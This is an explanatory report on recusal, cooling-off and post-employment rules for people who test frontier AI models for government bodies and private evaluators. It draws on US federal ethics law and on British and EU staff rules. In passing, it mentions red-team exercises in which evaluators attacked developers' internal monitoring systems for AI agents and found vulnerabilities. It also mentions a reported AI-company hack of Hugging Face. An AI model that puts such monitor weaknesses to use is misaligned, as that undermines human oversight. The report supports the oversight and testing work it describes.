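# Cooling-off periods, recusal and post-employment rules for AI testing staff

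## Who tests frontier AI, and which job moves the rules cover

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and only a few companies build them. Outside organisations test many of these models, before and after release, to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether its makers could lose control of it. Testers need much the same skills as the people who build the models, so testing organisations often recruit from developers (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and some testers later go to work for one. These moves create conflicts of interest, which governments and testing organisations handle with rules on recusal, cooling-off periods and work after leaving. The rules that apply to a tester depend mostly on who employs them.

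### The testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier AI for the US government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and its staff are federal employees, so federal ethics law applies to them. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report uses the earlier name, CAISI.

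Developers submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, under signed agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, when the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same story reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics reasonably worry about the centre's independence from politicians, but rules on job moves don't address that concern.

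The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its permanent staff fall under the rules for UK civil servants. In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act backs its requests to developers, whereas CAISI and AISI rely on voluntary cooperation. EU staff rules cover the AI Office's officials, and separate rules cover the outside experts it brings in.

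Private evaluators do a large share of the remaining work. The best known is METR, a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it makes heavy use of free model access from the developers. AISI is among its funders, and the AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, so public and private testing overlap. Another private evaluator, Apollo Research, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay. No civil-service law covers people simply because they work for either organisation. Their contracts and their employers' conflict-of-interest policies bind them.

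### What a test involves

Developers usually give the testing body access to a model before release. According to NIST, they often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Some of the models CAISI has tested were still unreleased in May 2026. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Testers also read documents. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it additional non-public material. In the report, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Some testers also get access to a company's internal systems. METR reported in its *Updates* in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October it described a similar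 exercise at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making this kind of arrangement standing practice, with embedded evaluators who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

A tester therefore knows that a model exists, roughly when it will be ready, how good it is and where its defences fail, all of which a rival or an investor would pay for. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality. Researchers evaluating an unreleased model keep knowledge of it among themselves and refer to it only by an animal codename. METR warns staff that even confirming they do not have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. It also flags betting on public prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge.

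Developers also have a stake in the test results. A favourable outside review supports the company's case that a model is safe to release, while an unfavourable one can delay the release, give a regulator grounds to act, or embarrass the company. METR found new vulnerabilities in both of its exercises on monitoring systems, which helps the engineers who must fix them, but the company may not want such findings made public. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that some earlier arrangements had required it to submit evaluation reports for the company's approval, but that the participating companies had no such right over this one.

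### Four moments in one career

The rules apply at four points when a researcher leaves a developer for a testing body and, a few years later, moves to another developer.

A researcher who moves from an AI developer to a testing body brings friendships, habits of thought and possibly shares in the old company. She may give her former colleagues the benefit of a doubt that she would not give to strangers, or judge them more harshly if she left angry. The usual rule is that, before the testing body assigns her any work, she discloses where she has worked, what she owns and any people close to her who work for a developer. Disclosure does not remove a conflict by itself, but it lets somebody other than the researcher decide what to do about it. Some testing bodies also disclose conflicts to readers. METR's policy, for example, is to name in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

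**Testing a former employer.** Six months after she starts, her old company submits a new model. Her loyalty could now affect a finding, so the relevant rule is recusal, which means staying out of a particular piece of work because of a personal tie to someone it affects. If she recuses herself properly, a colleague runs the tests, reads the transcripts and comments on the draft, and she does none of this. She keeps her job and continues to test other developers' models. But a test of a rival's model also affects her old employer, since the two compete for the same customers, and a recusal that names only her old employer does not cover that test.

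A developer's recruiter may write to a tester while she is testing that developer's model. She may then go easy on the model in the hope of an offer, perhaps without noticing. No contract exists yet, so nobody else can see the tie, and the rule has to rely on her to report it. Typically she must disclose the approach and recuse herself from work involving the developer while the talks last. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether the talks begin with the recruiter's message, her reply or the offer. An early starting point covers many messages that lead to nothing.

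Embedded evaluators share an office every day with people who could hire them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that evaluators with a badge and a desk will join the Friday drinks until "the staffers become almost your friends". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to see things as the company does. A rule triggered by job talks would miss this influence, because it can develop without anyone mentioning a job.

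A tester who takes a job at an AI developer creates two risks. The first is that she knows confidential things about her new employer's competitors. Someone who worked on METR's 2026 tests of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would have seen unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about three months. The second is that she has influence over her former colleagues, who trust her and will take her call when her new employer wants a test narrowed or the wording of a report softened.

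A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a job ends during which a person may not take certain work or deal with certain parties. It suits confidential information that goes out of date, as much of it does in AI, since an unreleased model's abilities stop being secret soon after release. It also gives personal influence time to fade. A cooling-off period can also apply when someone leaves a developer to become a tester, as a recusal from testing that developer's models that ends after a fixed time.

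A post-employment restriction is any limit on what a tester may do after leaving the testing body, whether or not it expires. A one-year ban on contacting the tester's old team is both a post-employment restriction and a cooling-off period. A permanent duty to keep a developer's secrets is a post-employment restriction but not a cooling-off period, because it never expires.

### Moves on record

People have moved in both directions since governments began testing frontier models:

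- Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024, a switch he explains in *Why I joined AISI*.
- Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, as Akin's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) records.
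- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of that institute, left in February 2025 and is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.
- Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR in 2026, having earlier spent time, as Benton notes in *About Me*, at the UK taskforce that became AISI.
- Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

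Christiano's second move does not fit the sequence of arriving, testing and leaving, because he stayed at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a current senior technical adviser there, and adds in a footnote that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations deals with the competitor problem by keeping him away from tests of OpenAI's rivals, but it also takes one of the government's most experienced evaluators off evaluation altogether. Financial News, in *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), reports that he ended a different tie in 2024 by leaving Anthropic's oversight trust when he entered government.

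A third response is to keep the person out of the job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official says only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the objection was about impartiality or politics. Recusal is the ordinary remedy for concerns about impartiality, but it would have been awkward here because a director recused from everything involving Anthropic could not do a good part of the job.

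Some ties involve no job move by the tester. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is married to Christiano. METR carried out the investigation and said that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after it ended. A rule based only on a tester's own employment history would not cover this tie.

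These moves give outsiders a reason to doubt a finding, and outsiders usually have no way to check it because the evidence is confidential. But none of the moves is evidence of bias. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, tells its grant assessors that a conflict of interest "does not imply wrongdoing", and the same holds here. Nor does a past job show which way a person would lean. Irving, for example, does not sound inclined to go easy on his old employers. He wrote that market forces put constant pressure on AI labs to choose speed over caution, and that he had felt uneasy doing safety work there that also sped up progress.

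### Trusted findings and enough testers

The rules serve two conflicting aims. The first is to produce findings that the public can trust. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already see the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies, and even a well-run test is of little use if nobody believes it. The second is to have enough people who can do the work. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Irving described technical work close to policy as even more understaffed than the rest of AI safety, particularly at the senior level. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that it lacks.

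Strict rules make evaluations harder to staff when few people are qualified to run them. Suppose ten people at a testing body can run a serious cybersecurity evaluation, and four of them came from the same developer in the past year. Recusal leaves six for that developer's next model. If the recusal also covers rival developers, as Christiano's does, the four have little left to test.

When testers are recused, the testing body loses some of their time. A tester subject to a cooling-off period after leaving gives up months in the jobs where their skills probably pay best. Some candidates will foresee this and turn the testing job down, which makes recruiting harder for the testing body. Better pay could offset this, but the bodies with the strictest rules don't always have the most money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times what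 CAISI gets in a year, but CAISI's staff are the ones whose later work is limited by federal law.

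## Recusal of government testers from matters involving past and prospective employers

Two sets of rules determine when a CAISI employee must stay away from a test. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers her own financial interests, her close family's, and those of a company with which she is negotiating a job. Federal ethics regulations also cover the appearance of bias, and they can keep her from testing a former employer's model even after she has cut every financial tie to the company. The British and EU rules are much shorter and leave more decisions to managers.

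### The one-year tie to a former employer

Under 5 CFR 2635.502, *Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), a federal employee has a covered relationship with anyone she has worked for within the last year. Work as a consultant or contractor counts, so a freelancer who spent a month attacking a developer's model to find its weaknesses has the same tie as a former employee. She also has a covered relationship with members of her household, with relatives she is close to, and with any organisation where her spouse, parent or child works or is seeking work. A government tester whose husband is seeking a seat on a developer's board therefore has a covered relationship with that developer, even if she has never worked for it.

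The tie to a former employer counts only when that employer is a party, or represents one, in a particular matter involving specific parties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* define such a matter as typically a proceeding that affects the parties' legal rights, or "an isolatable transaction or related set of transactions between identified parties". A test of one company's model under an agreement with that company seems to fit this definition, though CAISI does not appear to have published a view.

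The employee then asks whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality, and if so she should stay out of the matter. Two of the official examples involve product testing. In one, a Defense Department employee who tests a contractor's avionics learns that an adult child has joined the contractor's human resources division. The employee can keep testing because the child's work has nothing to do with avionics. In the other, an employee runs the office that is testing a new jet engine, and a lifelong best friend heads the division that makes it. Friendship is not on the list of covered relationships, but a catch-all clause lets employees use the same procedure for unlisted ties, and this employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality.

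By that standard, a researcher who helped train a model last autumn should not evaluate its successor this spring, but a qualified tester who used to run the same company's payroll probably could.

She does not have to decide alone. The agency designee, an official with authority to rule on these questions, can decide at her request, at her supervisor's request or unprompted. The designee can also authorise her to take part despite the appearance problem, if the government's interest in having her do the work outweighs the concern that people may question the agency's integrity. The regulation lists six factors that the designee may weigh:

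- the nature of the relationship
- the financial effect on the other party
- the importance of her role and how much discretion it carries
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of giving the work to someone else
- any change to her duties that would reduce the doubt

Her reputation for honesty is not a relevant consideration.

In one official example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has just left a brokerage house that the commission is investigating for insider trading. The designee may be unable to justify putting this person on the investigation, but might allow them to review a routine filing by the same firm. In AI testing, a designee might similarly not let a new employee judge whether a former employer's unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, but let them check that an old benchmark still runs on it.

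An authorisation also binds the employee, who cannot later recuse herself over the same circumstances. Without one, the recusal lasts for a year from the date she resigned from the company. The year counts even if she was outside government for all of it, so someone who joins CAISI twelve months after leaving a developer has no covered relationship with that developer. A supervisor may still give the work to somebody else. A note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of the impartiality rules confirms that managers can withhold an assignment over concerns the rules do not cover.

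### Leaving payments

Under 5 CFR 2635.503, the recusal lasts two years if the former employer gave the employee a "covered payment", previously called an "extraordinary payment", before she entered government. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines this as anything worth more than $10,000, including shares, that falls outside the employer's normal pay and benefits programme and that the employer decided to give after learning that she was being considered for a government post or had accepted one. The two years start on the day she receives the payment. Only the head of the agency, or someone with delegated authority, can waive the recusal.

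In the official example, a company's board votes to give a departing vice president $50,000 on top of the severance pay in its bylaws. The $50,000 counts, but the severance pay does not, because anyone leaving would get it.

At an AI company, the special payment would probably be equity. For example, a developer might let a researcher keep shares that departing staff normally forfeit, because she is joining CAISI. Putting this in a written policy would not help if the policy favoured people entering government over other leavers, since the regulation excludes such programmes. If a developer tried to encourage public service in this way, its former staff would be unable to work on its models in government for two years.

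### Shares in a developer

Shares that a researcher earned in the ordinary way are a bigger obstacle, because the statute on financial interests has no time limit. The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Her interests include those of her spouse, minor children, business partners and any organisation she serves as a director or employee. Giving advice, making recommendations and investigating all count as participation, so writing up test results would too.

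The regulations limit the ban to matters with a direct and predictable effect on the interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the interest, and predictable if the possibility of an effect is real rather than speculative. The size of the potential financial gain or loss is irrelevant at this stage.

Small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics (2009) set the limit at $15,000 for matters involving specific parties, counting the publicly traded securities that the employee, her spouse and her minor children hold in the affected companies. The exemption does not cover shares in a private company, whatever their value.

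Few people leaving a large developer would fall below that limit, even if the Office has since raised it. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, nearly 3,000 times the 2009 limit, though holdings must vary enormously and a recent recruit may have a tiny fraction of the average.

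A tester with a large holding can ask the official who appointed her for a waiver. The official may grant one, in writing and in advance, if she has fully disclosed the interest and the official finds that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. That finding would be hard to justify if she had several million dollars in the company whose model she is testing.

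She can also sell her stake, which ends the bar. CAISI could make her sell if recusal would take her off work central to her job, or if nobody else could readily do that work. She would then normally have at most 90 days to sell. An employee whose agency orders a sale may be able to defer the tax, but only by obtaining a certificate before selling.

Newly listed shares can be difficult to sell that quickly. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on Anthropic's first day of trading. An agency can consider how easily the shares can be sold and allow more time in cases of unusual hardship, but the tester still cannot do the test until she sells.

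### Talks with a future employer

The US rules apply to a CAISI tester once she begins seeking employment with a developer. According to the eCFR's *Definitions*, she does this when she contacts the developer about a possible job, or when she gives its recruiter any response other than a rejection. Ignoring the recruiter does not count, nor does having a public profile on a networking site.

The threshold for seeking employment is low. In one example, the head of a contractor's accounting division asks a visiting government auditor whether the auditor might be interested in leaving the government. The auditor begins seeking employment just by asking what kind of work would be involved. Small differences in wording can matter too. An official who replies, "I am not talking to anyone about employment until I leave the Government" has rejected the approach, but one who says she can't discuss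 a job during the current project and would like to once it is finished has begun seeking employment. A tester halfway through an evaluation would naturally give the second answer, and would then have to drop the evaluation.

Friendly contact does not trigger the rule if nobody mentions a job. A paralegal who visits a neighbour's law firm and hears about life there is not seeking employment. The cultural capture that Lilian Edwards warned of could therefore become extensive without anyone having to recuse themselves.

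Once a tester is seeking a job with a developer, she must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the developer's finances. Until the two sides begin negotiating, the agency designee can authorise her in writing to continue. They are negotiating once they discuss possible employment with a view to reaching an agreement, even if nobody has mentioned salary. The criminal statute then applies, and in most cases she can continue only with a formal waiver.

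A tester's recusal over a prospective employer ends when either side rejects the possibility of a job and all discussions have stopped. If the tester sent an unsolicited CV and the company showed no interest, the recusal ends after two months. The agency can extend the recusal after talks fail. In one example, an SEC employee may have to stay off an investigation of a law firm's client after the firm turns the employee down, because people might doubt that the employee could still be fair.

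If the talks succeed, the recusal lasts until she leaves government, when a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, applies. A promise to take someone back has the same effect as a job offer. The eCFR gives the example of an accountant who takes two years of unpaid leave from a corporation to work for a bank regulator, with the corporation's agreement that the accountant can return. During that time, the accountant must stay out of every matter that would directly and predictably affect the corporation. A researcher whom a developer lent to CAISI on these terms could not test that developer's models.

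Most employees do not have to tell anyone that they are looking for work unless they need to explain a recusal. Officials who file public financial disclosures, most of them senior, must notify an ethics official within three business days of starting negotiations. A junior tester can therefore discuss a job with a developer without disclosing it, as long as none of her work affects that developer.

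### British and EU duties

UK law sets no standard period for which civil servants must recuse themselves from matters involving a former employer. The Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and it forbids staff to use their position to further private interests. Under the Civil Service Management Code, staff must also tell their department about any business interests or shareholdings, their own or their immediate family's, that they could further through their official position. They must then follow the department's instructions on keeping, managing or selling them. This duty covers a job that ended a few months ago less clearly than it covers a shareholding, so such a job falls mainly under the general requirement of impartiality.

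Beyond these codes, AISI does not appear to have published its own rules for testers who come from developers. It also does not appear to have explained how it handles secondees, who work at the institute while another employer keeps their job open. A secondee from a developer would have the same divided loyalty as the accountant in the American example, and the general duties do not cover what should happen in that case.

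The best-known British case is that of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce that became AISI. When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models.

Articles 11 and 11a of the Staff Regulations cover EU officials and the institutions' temporary and contract staff. Under Article 11, candidates declare any actual or potential conflict of interest on a form before they are hired. The appointing authority, which has the power to hire, must examine the form and take any conflict into account in a reasoned opinion. Officials returning from leave on personal grounds go through a similar check.

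Article 11a applies once officials are in the job. An official may not deal with a matter in which she has a personal interest, direct or indirect, that could impair her independence. If she receives such a matter, she must report it immediately, and the authority may take her off it. The article also forbids her to keep or acquire a stake in a company under her institution's authority if its kind or size might impair her independence. For AI Office staff, this covers shares in a frontier developer, so an official with a large holding may have to sell, whereas an American tester can often keep her shares and recuse herself.

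Neither the British duty to declare interests nor Article 11a specifies when an exchange with a recruiter becomes an interest. A job offer from a developer would surely count, but replying to a recruiter's message out of curiosity might not.

### One researcher and two developers

Suppose a researcher leaves developer A in January and joins a government institute in March. In June the institute asks her to test new models from A and its rival, B. She helped build A's earlier models, received no special payment on leaving, and may still own shares in A, which is publicly traded.

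| Assignment in June | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, no shares in A | Recusal until January, unless the designee authorises her | She raises the tie and the department decides | She reports the tie if it could impair her independence, and the authority decides |
| Test B, no shares in A | Usually allowed | Usually allowed, at the department's discretion | Usually allowed |
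| Test A, large holding in A | A crime without a sale or waiver | She declares the shares and the department may tell her to sell | Not allowed, and she may have to sell |
| Test B, large holding in A | Depends on whether the result would directly affect A | She declares the shares and the department decides | Doubtful, because indirect interests count |

If she holds no shares in A, she would have to recuse herself from the test of A's model under the American rules, because she left A five months ago, A is a party to the test, and a reasonable person would doubt her judgement of a successor to models she helped to build. The recusal covers about ten of her first twelve months in the job.

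Whether she should work on the test of B's model is less clear. A is not a party to that test, so the former-employer clause does not apply, but the catch-all clause might. In one example from the Office of Government Ethics, a federal employee has offered to buy a restaurant from a property developer who is bidding to lease office space to the government. The employee should not evaluate that bid or a competitor's. The bids compete for the same lease, and the same reasoning would apply if the institute were ranking A's and B's models against each other or testing both for one government purchase. If the tests are separate, there is little reason to keep her from testing B's model.

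If she kept her shares, the statute bars her from A's test for as long as she holds them. It may also bar her from B's test, depending on how directly the result would affect A, and two official examples reach different conclusions. In one, from the eCFR, an employee sits on a panel choosing a library search system. The employee and spouse own most of a computer company that has not bid, but one of its competitors has. The employee can stay on the panel because any effect on the couple's company would be "at most indirect and speculative".

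The other example, from the Office of Government Ethics, involves a new lung cancer drug. A member of the committee reviewing it owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug, and approval would reduce that company's sales. The member may take part only because of an exemption for holdings of up to $25,000 in affected companies that are not parties, so a larger holding would presumably be a problem.

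Frontier AI falls between these cases. A few companies compete for the same customers, as in the drug example. But a voluntary CAISI test does not license a model for sale, so any effect on A's share price depends on what B, its customers and perhaps other agencies do with the result. Most capability tests therefore look more like the library case. If the test would determine whether B could release its model or win a large government contract, the situation is closer to the drug case, and a researcher with millions of dollars in A should recuse themselves.

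The size of a researcher's holding can determine which models she may test. Under the 2009 limits, a researcher with $22,000 in A's shares could not test A's model but could test B's, even if B's result directly affected A. With $10,000 in A's shares, the statute would not bar her from testing either model, and only the one-year tie would keep her from testing A's.

A clause in the Code of Federal Regulations makes even that tie uncertain. It treats anyone who qualifies for an exemption from the financial-interest statute as also cleared under the impartiality rule. On a literal reading, a researcher with a few shares in company A could test its model, while one with no shares could not. An ethics official would presumably apply the clause only to doubts raised by the shares.

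In Britain, the department's decisions could match those under the American rules or be stricter or looser, and outsiders would have no detailed published standard to compare them with. In the EU, shares in A could more easily keep her off B's model, since Article 11a covers indirect interests and does not require A to be a party. The article is less clear about her past job. It mentions family and financial interests in particular, so the authority would have to decide whether loyalty to former colleagues also impairs her independence. The authority should have considered this when she was hired, because her form would have shown where she had worked.

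The American rules also help explain Christiano's recusal. Because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the statute treats the foundation's financial interests as his, even if he owns no shares. That is enough to bar him from tests of OpenAI's models. He also stays out of every other developer's evaluations, which is probably more than the statute requires.

### Small teams

Recusal assumes that somebody else can do the work. ABC News describes CAISI as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader.

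When a tester's work is hard to reassign, the American rules treat that difficulty as a reason to let her take part despite a conflict from a past job, but as a reason to make her sell shares that create a conflict. Requiring the sale seems right, since it removes the conflict and keeps the tester. But the rule on past jobs weakens the safeguard as more of a team comes from one company. Suppose five of an institute's six biology evaluators left the same developer within the past year. The sixth cannot run a full evaluation of that developer's next model alone, so the designee will be under pressure to authorise some of the others to take part, even though this is when outsiders would have most reason to doubt the result.

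Managers may also have to be recused, because direct and active supervision of a subordinate's work counts as taking part in it under the financial-interest statute. A team leader with a large holding in A therefore cannot oversee the people who test A's model, and a small institute may have nobody else senior enough to check their work.

The institute could change the tester's duties instead of choosing between full recusal and full participation. A recent employee of A could prepare the computing environment and explain how A's models tend to behave, while people with no tie to A choose the tests, grade the answers and write the conclusions. The institute would keep most of her expertise. She would still need the designee's authorisation, since preparing a test is part of testing, but the case for granting it would be much stronger.

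A tester may also have to recuse herself from most of her work if she is discussing a job with a developer whose models make up much of the team's workload. The agency may then let her take annual or unpaid leave while she looks for a job. This protects the test but leaves the team without her before she has resigned.

### Shared test methods

Much of a testing body's work does not concern any one developer. Staff write sets of questions, choose how many attempts a model gets and set the score at which a capability counts as dangerous, then apply the same method to every developer's models. Under US ethics rules, this work is at most a "particular matter of general applicability", which focuses on an identifiable class, such as frontier developers, but does not involve specific parties.

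The one-year and two-year recusals do not cover broad matters such as legislation that affects a whole industry. The eCFR gives the example of an Interior Department employee who received a covered payment from a coal mine operator. For two years, the employee cannot help decide whether that company must restore a particular site, but can help draft land-restoration legislation that affects every coal mine.

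The researcher from A could therefore spend June designing the biology test that both A's and B's models will take in July, although she could not run it on A's. This gap is serious because designing a test involves many choices, while running a fixed one leaves limited room for bias. Someone who knows A's models well may prefer a format that suits them without noticing. Under these rules, only her supervisor could keep her from designing the test, by assigning the work differently.

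If she owns shares in A, the financial-interest statute may still require her recusal, because it covers general matters as well as those with specific parties. It would apply if the method directly and predictably affected developers' finances and her holding was too large for an exemption. A danger threshold that triggered legal duties would probably have that effect, but a research benchmark with no consequences for developers probably would not.

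The job-seeking rules also cover general matters. In one example, a Food and Drug Administration employee writing a regulation on research criteria for approving drugs must stop once she begins discussing a job with a pharmaceutical company. As an exception, a tester who has only sent a company an unsolicited CV can continue general work until the company shows interest, but she cannot work on a test of that company's model.

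Article 11a does not distinguish between general matters and those involving specific parties, so an AI Office official would have to report a disqualifying interest in either case. A British department could set conditions on both kinds of work. An institute in any of the three systems could have people from other developers review a draft method before anyone uses it, which would catch some of the bias without taking the designer off the work.

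### What the public can see

Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published a recusal, authorisation or waiver for any of its testers. Christiano's recusal is public because the OpenAI Foundation disclosed it.

There may be other cases that nobody has announced. Under the United States Code, an agency must give the public a copy of an individual financial-interest waiver on request, though it may withhold parts of it, and a person has to know to ask. An authorisation to work on a former employer's model may never be written down, since the designee needs to document it only if the employee asks. Most recusals require no paperwork either, because an employee recuses herself by not taking part. A reader of a CAISI evaluation therefore cannot tell from these rules alone whether its lead tester worked for the developer six months earlier.

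## US federal limits on what testers may do after leaving government

A tester can leave CAISI and immediately join a developer whose model she tested earlier that year. The main federal statute on work after government, 18 U.S.C. 207, contains seven restrictions, and breaking them is a crime. They limit what a former official may do for a new employer, mostly contacting the government on its behalf. None of them stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer, as the Office of Government Ethics' guide *18 U.S.C. § 207* points out.

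The statute therefore limits a former tester's influence over her old colleagues much more than her use of what she knows about other developers' unreleased models. Only one of the seven restrictions depends on confidential information, and it covers trade and treaty negotiations. For a year after leaving government, someone who worked on such a negotiation may not use restricted government records to advise anyone about it. That would cover a CAISI employee who had helped negotiate an AI treaty, but not one who knows the weaknesses of a rival's next model. Any duty to keep those weaknesses secret has to come from other laws or from agreements she has signed.

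### What counts as contacting the government

The implementing regulation, 5 CFR part 2641, defines the terms and illustrates them with dozens of hypothetical examples. Under its section *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, a former employee makes a communication when she gives a federal employee information of any kind and intends it to be attributed to her. She makes an appearance by being physically present, even if she stays silent. Either one breaks the rule only if she acts for someone else and intends to influence the government. She shows that intent if she asks for an approval or a benefit, or tries to affect how the government handles an issue that is open to dispute.

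Former officials may legally help a new employer behind the scenes. In one example, an official who administered a company's agricultural research contract goes to work for that company. A vice president asks her for a paper on whom to contact at her old agency and what to say to them, so that the company can get more money and win a dispute over a clause. She may write it. A former CAISI tester could likewise tell a developer which of her old colleagues decides what goes into a report and which arguments would persuade them to soften it, although the law bars her from making those arguments to them herself.

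She does have to stay anonymous. A consultant's report for a client counts as a communication from her if it carries her firm's name and she expects the agency to know who wrote it. A message passed through a third party can also count if she allows that person to name her as its source.

Attending a meeting can also count as an appearance with intent to influence. In another example, a company pays a former regional head of the workplace safety agency to come to an informal meeting about an inspection of the company, and introduces her as its compliance adviser. Her attendance counts even though she says nothing about the case. A developer that brought a former tester to a meeting about her own findings would create the same problem, especially if her old team were there.

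Former employees may usually exchange undisputed facts with the government. A former Defense Department employee who is writing a radar manual may ask the department how the device works. However, a former medical officer may not send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trial data on a new employer's drug, even if the letter contains only facts, because its purpose is to win approval. In an example close to AI testing, an official visits a bidder to evaluate its proposed testing procedure and asks a former colleague who now works for the bidder about the equipment. The former colleague may answer the questions but may not argue that the procedure is good.

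A former tester could therefore tell CAISI which safeguards were switched off in the version it received, if CAISI asked and nobody disputed the point. She would have to stop if the discussion turned to whether the missing safeguards made a result unfair.

The rule does not cover some contacts. She may lobby members of Congress, because they are not "employees of the United States" for this purpose. She may publish an opinion piece for her employer, or speak at a large conference that the government does not sponsor and where many attendees are not federal employees. She may also write to CAISI solely on her own behalf. Purely social contact is allowed too, but a conversation with her former supervisor at a party is no longer purely social if she starts discussing the developer's case.

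### The permanent ban

The first restriction covers all former employees, whatever their rank or pay. They may not contact any federal agency or court, including those they never worked for, on someone else's behalf and with intent to influence it, about a particular matter involving specific parties in which they took part "personally and substantially" while in government. The ban applies only if the government is a party to the matter or has a direct and substantial interest in it. It lasts as long as the matter does, which may be a few months or many years.

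CAISI's testing agreement with a developer almost certainly counts, and the talks that precede it can count too. In an FDA example, a company seeks advice on a product before applying for approval, and supplies the product's composition, safety data and study designs. An employee who was substantially involved in giving that advice may not later represent the company on the application. A tester who helped a developer plan the tests of an unreleased model would be in much the same position.

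Whether a test of the developer's next model is the same matter as the earlier test depends largely on how CAISI writes its agreements, and it does not appear to have published their full text. Under the regulation, a contract is almost always a single matter. For example, a contract to install near-identical satellite links at an agency's 20 field offices is one matter. So if a single agreement covers all of a developer's models, the starting assumption is that a tester who worked on one of them may not represent the developer on the others.

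CAISI could try to rebut that assumption. An engineer might supervise work on an oil spill in Maine under a large Navy clean-up contract and then join the contractor. The Navy may treat a later job under the same contract, removing lead paint in Connecticut, as a separate matter. But a person who took part in awarding or overseeing the whole contract remains barred from every job under it. By analogy, CAISI might let a former biology tester represent a developer on a later model's cybersecurity test, but not the person who negotiated the testing agreement.

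Separate agreements usually create separate matters, unless one was made with the other in mind. Other factors include whether the two matters involve the same facts, parties, issues and confidential information, and how much time has passed. A new model six months later, with different abilities and its own agreement, would probably be a new matter. A slightly updated version that CAISI tested to see whether the developer had fixed the original's weaknesses would probably be part of the same matter.

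If each test is a separate matter, the "permanent" ban may no longer cover anything soon after the model comes out, but if the agreement is the matter, the ban applies to the tester for as long as the agreement runs.

The ban applies only if the tester's work was significant to the matter, and scheduling meetings or checking budgets is not enough. In one example, a programmer at the International Trade Commission develops software for analysing complaints of unfair trade practices, enters the data for one complaint, runs the program and passes on the results. She has not participated substantially in that complaint. A CAISI engineer who only ran a fixed benchmark might use the same argument to escape the ban. It would be weaker at CAISI, because the score may be the agency's main product, whereas at the commission someone else still had to judge the complaint. A tester who devised the attacks,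 read the transcripts or wrote the conclusions could not plausibly use this argument.

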